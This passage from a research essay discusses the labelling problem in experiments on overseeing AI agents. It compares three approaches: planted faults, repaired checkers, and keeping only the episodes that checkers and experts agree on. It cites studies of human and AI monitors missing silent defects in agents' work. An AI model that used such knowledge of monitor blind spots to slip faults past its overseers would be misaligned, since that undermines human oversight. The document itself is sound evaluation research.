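All of these formulas assume the expert's verdict is correct. Kluger and Bates explicitly assume that the expensive measurement has no error. Experts' mistakes distort the estimate most where the checker is usually right. Suppose experts misjudge 5% of episodes at random. On routine episodes, the checker's apparent error rate would rise from 2% to 6.8%, because nearly every expert mistake would look like a checker error. On hard episodes, it would rise only from 30% to 32%. The overall estimate would be 11.8% instead of 7.6%, and reviewing more episodes would not remove this bias.

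A second expert should therefore judge every episode on which the first expert disagreed with the checker, and a random sample of those on which they agreed. The second expert should not know which group an episode came from. The experimenter can weight the second reviews by the same method as the first, and the two experts can settle differences by comparing their evidence.

Assigning episodes to experts at random also helps. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, the statistician Mahalanobis introduced this idea in 1946 to measure how much interviewers affected survey answers. If one expert finds checker errors in 12% of a random share of the episodes and another in 4% of a different random share, the difference may come from their standards instead of the episodes. When there are only a few interviewers, such differences can be larger than the sampling error. Most audits of agents'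 episodes use only a few experts, so the experimenter should report each expert's results as well as the combined estimate.

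## Can an experiment avoid the problem by choosing or building its episodes?

An experimenter can partly avoid the problem by planting known faults in good work, repairing the checker, or keeping only the episodes on which the checker and experts agree. All three can give better labels than the original checker. But planting faults and discarding disagreements also change what the overseers have to judge, and a repaired checker can still be wrong.

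### Planting a known fault

An experimenter could take an episode in which the agent did the task and change the episode so that the task is no longer done. The experimenter can then label it a failure because of that change, without needing a checker to detect the failure.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, used this method to study how people oversee a coding agent. Each of 36 participants used the agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect and failed a set of automatic checks, and in the other two it had a silent defect and passed them. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

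One task was to total each member's charges, and the silent defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero. Another task was to merge overlapping classes in the same room, and the faulty code also merged classes that were back to back.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). The rate ranged from 8% for the merged classes to 75% for the refunds, while average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50 out of 5 on every task. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5. They nearly always did more than run the supplied checks, but the extra work produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 cases, and they misread that evidence in five of them.

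An experimenter who used the automatic checks as reference labels would have counted all 43 unfixed programs as successes. Planting the defects avoids that error, but the 39% is an average over six defects, and a different six could have given a very different figure.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested AI judges on planted faults, and its results show why an experiment also needs the clean original of each faulty episode. A script handled simulated customer-support requests correctly. A program then changed one step, for example to issue a refund without checking eligibility, and replayed the run so that everything after the change was consistent with it. This produced 300 faulty runs, covering six types of fault, and 100 clean ones.

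One judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have detected them, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs of each type. It flagged their clean originals just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

This judge's result on those four types is zero. When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. A smaller model with the same instructions caught 99% of all the faults, but only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

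An experimenter can also deliberately plant faults that a checker misses. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, did this for part of AgentMonBench, a benchmark for AI systems that monitor coding agents. They made 500 substitutions in the code of 100 software projects, and each substitution changed one documented behaviour. They kept a substitution only if the project's existing tests still passed and a new test for that behaviour passed before the change and failed after it.

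For another part of the benchmark, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from task documents and left the code alone. The monitor has to detect behaviour that the document no longer specifies. Such a case has no correct pass or fail verdict, but the researchers know exactly what is missing, so they can test how a monitor handles ambiguity. The annotations still involve some judgement, and two reviewers agreed on 92.4% of those for deleted requirements and 93.6% of those for substitutions.

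*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) combines planted and natural errors across five datasets of written solutions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. For the science questions, a model drafted a deceptive solution with its first error marked, and experts rewrote most of the drafts to make them subtler. Other datasets contain models' own mistakes, which experts located and explained. An experimenter who knows where the error is can check whether an overseer rejected the work for the right reason. With only a pass or fail label, an overseer who objects to an imaginary fault in bad work counts as correct.

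### Planted faults and real ones

Tests with planted errors can greatly overstate how well a system catches real ones. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested a system that withholds answers to database questions when its confidence score is low. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. Fixed rules caught every error of four kinds, such as references to nonexistent database tables. Catching the other four kinds relied on an AI judge, and the table compares those errors with the answering model's own mistakes.

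| Error | Wrong answers withheld (%) | Correct answers withheld (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: wrong time period | 90.0 | 41.7 | 48.3 |
| Planted: question misread | 75.0 | 33.3 | 41.7 |
| Planted: wrong calculation | 75.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Planted: partial answer | 70.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Model's own mistakes | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |

The last row compares answers to different questions and uses labels from an AI grader, so its 8-point difference is less certain than the others, though the gap is still very large.

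Mohammadi found a similar drop after letting a model run the support desk for 60 episodes. The rules marked 13 of these as failures, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked every step flagged six of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The seven it missed ended with a reply that read like a resolution, which the planted faults never did.

Planted faults can also be harder to spot than real ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT. People found these bugs harder to spot than those in ordinary ChatGPT answers. One reason is that a rater had already noticed each of the ordinary bugs. Another is that the contractors looked for bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. Choosing faults this way puts any arm that uses the same critic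 at a disadvantage. All 325 planted bugs in the programming set of *FindTheFlaws* are ones that GPT-4 had missed, so the set puts GPT-4 at this disadvantage.

Overseers may also behave differently when faults are common. Two-thirds of the tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study began with a defect. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the rise, but one participant said the results had suggested "a trap in the questions".

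Comparisons between arms may carry over from planted cases to real ones better than detection rates do. Sun and colleagues tested an aid that organises the evidence in an agent's code or record before a monitor reads it. Besides the planted cases, AgentMonBench has 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The aid helped all eight models locate the relevant evidence, for both the planted substitutions and the real sessions. In *DataTrace* (2026), three models that traced faults in data processing ranked in the same order on planted faults and on ten real incidents, although the two sets shared no fault types. The best model found the cause of 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the real ones. The matching order is weak evidence because it comes from only three models and ten incidents.

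An overseer might also detect the editing instead of the fault. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues' (2026) requirements for a planted fault include that no simple rule can find it from traces of how it was made, and that people confirm it is a real fault. Neither of their own two sets of planted faults met all the requirements. In one set, the edit broke a regularity in the record, and a simple rule found the fault every time. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) includes 60 harmless edits as controls, such as reordered fields or an extra zero after a decimal. A judge that flags these is reacting to the edit.

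The supposedly clean original may contain a fault. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who could see the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without a critique lowered the rating of "flawless" answers by a similar amount only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, so it is not the share of all "flawless" answers with a fault. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues started with 187 mathematics and science questions that had expert solutions and kept 95, partly because some of the original material contained mistakes.

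If an original has a hidden fault, its label is wrong, but the planted version is still correctly labelled a failure. If 10% of the originals have hidden faults, 5% of the labels in a balanced set are wrong, and an overseer who notices the real fault is marked wrong each time. Originals chosen only because a checker passed them will include the checker's false passes, so experts need to verify the originals.

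### Repairing the checker

Repairing a checker takes work once per task, after which the experimenter can re-score every recorded episode of that task at almost no cost, as Song and colleagues did with robot simulations. Suppose there are *T* tasks and auditing each takes *a* hours, *D* of them need a repair that takes *f* hours, and expert review takes *r* hours for each of *N* episodes. Repair is cheaper if

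*Ta* + *Df* < *Nr*.

Auditing 100 tasks at one hour each and repairing 30 of them at six hours each takes 280 hours. At the earlier rate of 1.5 hours per episode, experts could review about 187 episodes in that time. Under these assumed figures, auditing and repairing the tasks takes less time than reviewing the episodes once there are two episodes per task. Reviewing the episodes takes less time if an experiment uses each task only once so that overseers cannot learn from an earlier attempt.

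The largest recent example is Terminal-Bench 2.0. Before release, its developers used human review, AI-assisted review and attempts to exploit the tests. Within months, users had filed more than 50 defect reports. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) describes repairs to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks and compares 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. The rankings were very similar (rank correlation 0.958), but some agents moved by up to three places, and the two weakest scored lower after the repairs.

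Not all of these repairs would help with episodes already recorded. In one task, the checker required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte identical, which the instruction did not mention. The repair added this requirement to the instruction, which is fair to future agents, but a recorded agent worked from the old instruction, and so will anyone overseeing its episode. To re-score that episode, the experimenter has to remove the requirement from the checker instead. Other repairs changed the software or memory available to the agent, which also requires new episodes.

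*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes the same choice in a chemistry task. The maintainers could make the checker expect the format the instruction requested, or change the instruction to ask for drug names. Such changes alter what the benchmark measures, so the paper recommends that a person approve each one.

A repaired checker needs to be tested on valid alternatives and on incomplete or wrong work. Dong and colleagues recommend both kinds of test for checkers in general. In the OSWorld task described earlier, the script rejected "Mount Huashan.jpg" as a name for a photograph of Mount Hua. A hasty repair might accept any name containing "Hua", which would fix the false fail but also accept "Huangshan.jpg", the name of a different mountain. Testing only valid names would not reveal the new error. Buchanan and colleagues saw proposals of this kind, which loosened a text pattern without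 fixing the underlying problem. A mistaken repair can also affect every episode of the task.

Even good repairs cover only the problems that someone has noticed. Buchanan and colleagues' AI auditors helped find candidates for repair, but their reported precision and recall correspond to 35 flagged tasks, including 20 of the 28 that were repaired. They missed the other eight even though the test favoured them, since their findings had helped determine the repairs. The recorded episodes may also contain valid solutions that nobody has noticed, and the repaired checker will keep rejecting these until a person reviews them.

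If the experimenter looks for defects only where overseers dispute a verdict, repairing those defects creates the same bias as re-auditing only the disputed episodes. The experimenter can avoid this by auditing every task before the overseers start.

### Keeping only the agreed episodes

Discarding every episode on which the checker and experts disagree produces very clean labels, because a wrong label survives only if both made the same mistake. Buchanan and colleagues write that filtering out doubtful tasks "trades coverage for precision", and in an oversight experiment the lost coverage can change the result.

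In the earlier example, the checker is wrong on 76 of 1,000 episodes, 60 of them hard. If the experts are always right, the experimenter discards those 76 and keeps 924 correctly labelled episodes. The table shows how this changes the measured effect of assistance in the three earlier cases.

| Effect of assistance | True change, all episodes (points) | Scored by the checker (points) | After discarding disagreements (points) |
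|---|---|---|---|
| Helps on all hard episodes, errors independent | +4.0 | +1.6 | +3.0 |
| Helps only where the checker is wrong | +2.4 | −2.4 | 0.0 |
| Spreads the checker's mistakes | −3.6 | +3.6 | 0.0 |

The figures in the last column are correct for the 924 episodes that remain. But discarding the disagreements hides both the benefit in the second case and the harm in the third, because both occur only in the discarded episodes.

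Excluding doubtful items can remove a large share of a dataset. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 of the 319 questions in one medical set as unreliable because neither of two clinicians had chosen the official answer. They had deliberately picked questions on which GPT-4 mostly disagreed with the answer key, which probably raised the share of faulty keys. In another set, expert reviewers marked individual sentences in arguments about law, surgery and Lojban. An experimenter who dropped the sentences that only one reviewer objected to would lose 890 of the 2,786 (32%) that drew any objection.

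What counts as too unclear to keep also varies. Venkat and Anjali had an AI grader leave out unclear answers and answers to ambiguous questions. It left out 19 of 1,534 answers, while a rebuilt version of the same grader left out 93 of the same 1,534.

Exclusion doesn't save expert time either, since experts have to judge an episode before anyone knows whether they agree with the checker. Their verdict can then usually replace the checker's, so the experimenter can keep the episode. Exclusion makes more sense for episodes that experts cannot settle.

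### Matching the method to the question

| Method | Certainty of labels | Realism | Cost | Ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | High for the faulty version, while the original needs verification | Low to moderate | Building and testing each fault | Only those the experimenter creates |
| Repaired checker | Moderate, with unnoticed errors remaining | High | Auditing every task and repairing some | Kept, but scored under one reading |
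| Agreed episodes only | Very high | Natural work, but a selected part of it | As much as full expert review | Mostly removed |

Planted faults are well suited to testing whether overseers notice a particular kind of failure and whether assistance helps them do so, but they can't show how often overseers would catch an agent's own mistakes. A repaired checker is better for measuring how well overseers judge an agent's ordinary work on a fixed set of tasks, if experts spot-check the new verdicts. Agreed episodes can show whether overseers succeed when the outcome is clear, which helps test whether they understand the instructions and the interface. Doing well on them is only weak evidence that overseers can judge contested work.

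To compare arms, an experimenter can combine planted faults with a smaller sample of natural episodes that experts have verified. If assistance helps on the planted faults but not on the natural episodes, the planted faults may be unlike the agent's own, or the natural sample may be too small to show the benefit. Having experts verify more natural episodes would help distinguish these explanations.
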